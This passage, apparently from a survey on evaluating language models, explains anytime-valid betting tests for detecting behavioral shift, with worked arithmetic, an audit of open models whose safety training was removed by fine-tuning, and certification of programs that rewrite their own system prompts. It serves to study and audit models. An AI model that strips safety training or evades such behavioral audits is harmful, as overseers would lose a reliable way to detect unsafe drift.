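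The automated judge may change over time too. *Who Drifted* (2026) presents a method for distinguishing changes in the judge from changes in the model.

### Tests that allow stopping at any time

An evaluator may also want to check the results as they come in and stop once they are clear. Ordinary p-values aren't valid for this. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who keeps checking a p-value as data accumulate will eventually reject even a true null hypothesis.

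*Anytime-valid* tests solve this by treating evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The evaluator starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, using bets that don't increase wealth on average if the null is true. By Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 0.05, the evaluator can therefore check after every answer and reject the null as soon as wealth reaches 20. *CELEUS* (2026) uses this rule to calculate confidence intervals for a language model's error rate that stay valid no matter when the evaluation stops.

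For paired yes/no marks, the evaluator can bet half their wealth that the next changed answer will be safer. If it is, they multiply their wealth by 1.5, and if not, by 0.5. When the two directions are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1. In the strongest fraud family, 18 answers became safer and 6 less safe, so the final wealth is

1.5^18 × 0.5^6 ≈ 23,

enough to reject. Betting a quarter each time would have ended at only 9.9, so the result depends on choosing a good bet beforehand. The freedom to stop early also has a cost. With half-wealth bets, the evaluator needs eight safer answers in a row to reach 20, while an ordinary one-sided test with a fixed number of prompts needs five.

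Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let a neural network learn from earlier answers how to bet. They removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning, saved ten checkpoints of each and compared the toxicity of each checkpoint's answers with that of the original model's. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. When they compared a model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. The test detects any change in the distribution of toxicity scores beyond a chosen tolerance, so the evaluator still has to check whether toxicity rose or fell.

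Each new checkpoint is a new hypothesis, even if its test allows early stopping. Carrying wealth over from one checkpoint to the next would keep the risk of a false alarm at 5% across the whole series as long as nothing has changed. But after a real change, wealth may already be high when an unchanged checkpoint arrives. The evaluator still has to divide α among the checkpoints to identify which ones changed.

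*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines early stopping, non-inferiority and a divided α for programs that repeatedly edit themselves. In each round, a new version must improve on the target tasks and stay within a margin on the control tasks. The method can accept a named version, declare that none qualifies, or return "undecided", which keeps the current program. The first two verdicts have separate error limits, so running out of data never counts as evidence that no version qualifies. In six recorded series in which a model rewrote its own system prompt, the method reached a decision in every round after reading 19.4% of the scores on average, with no wrong verdicts. The guarantee covers only the fixed set of tasks in each round.
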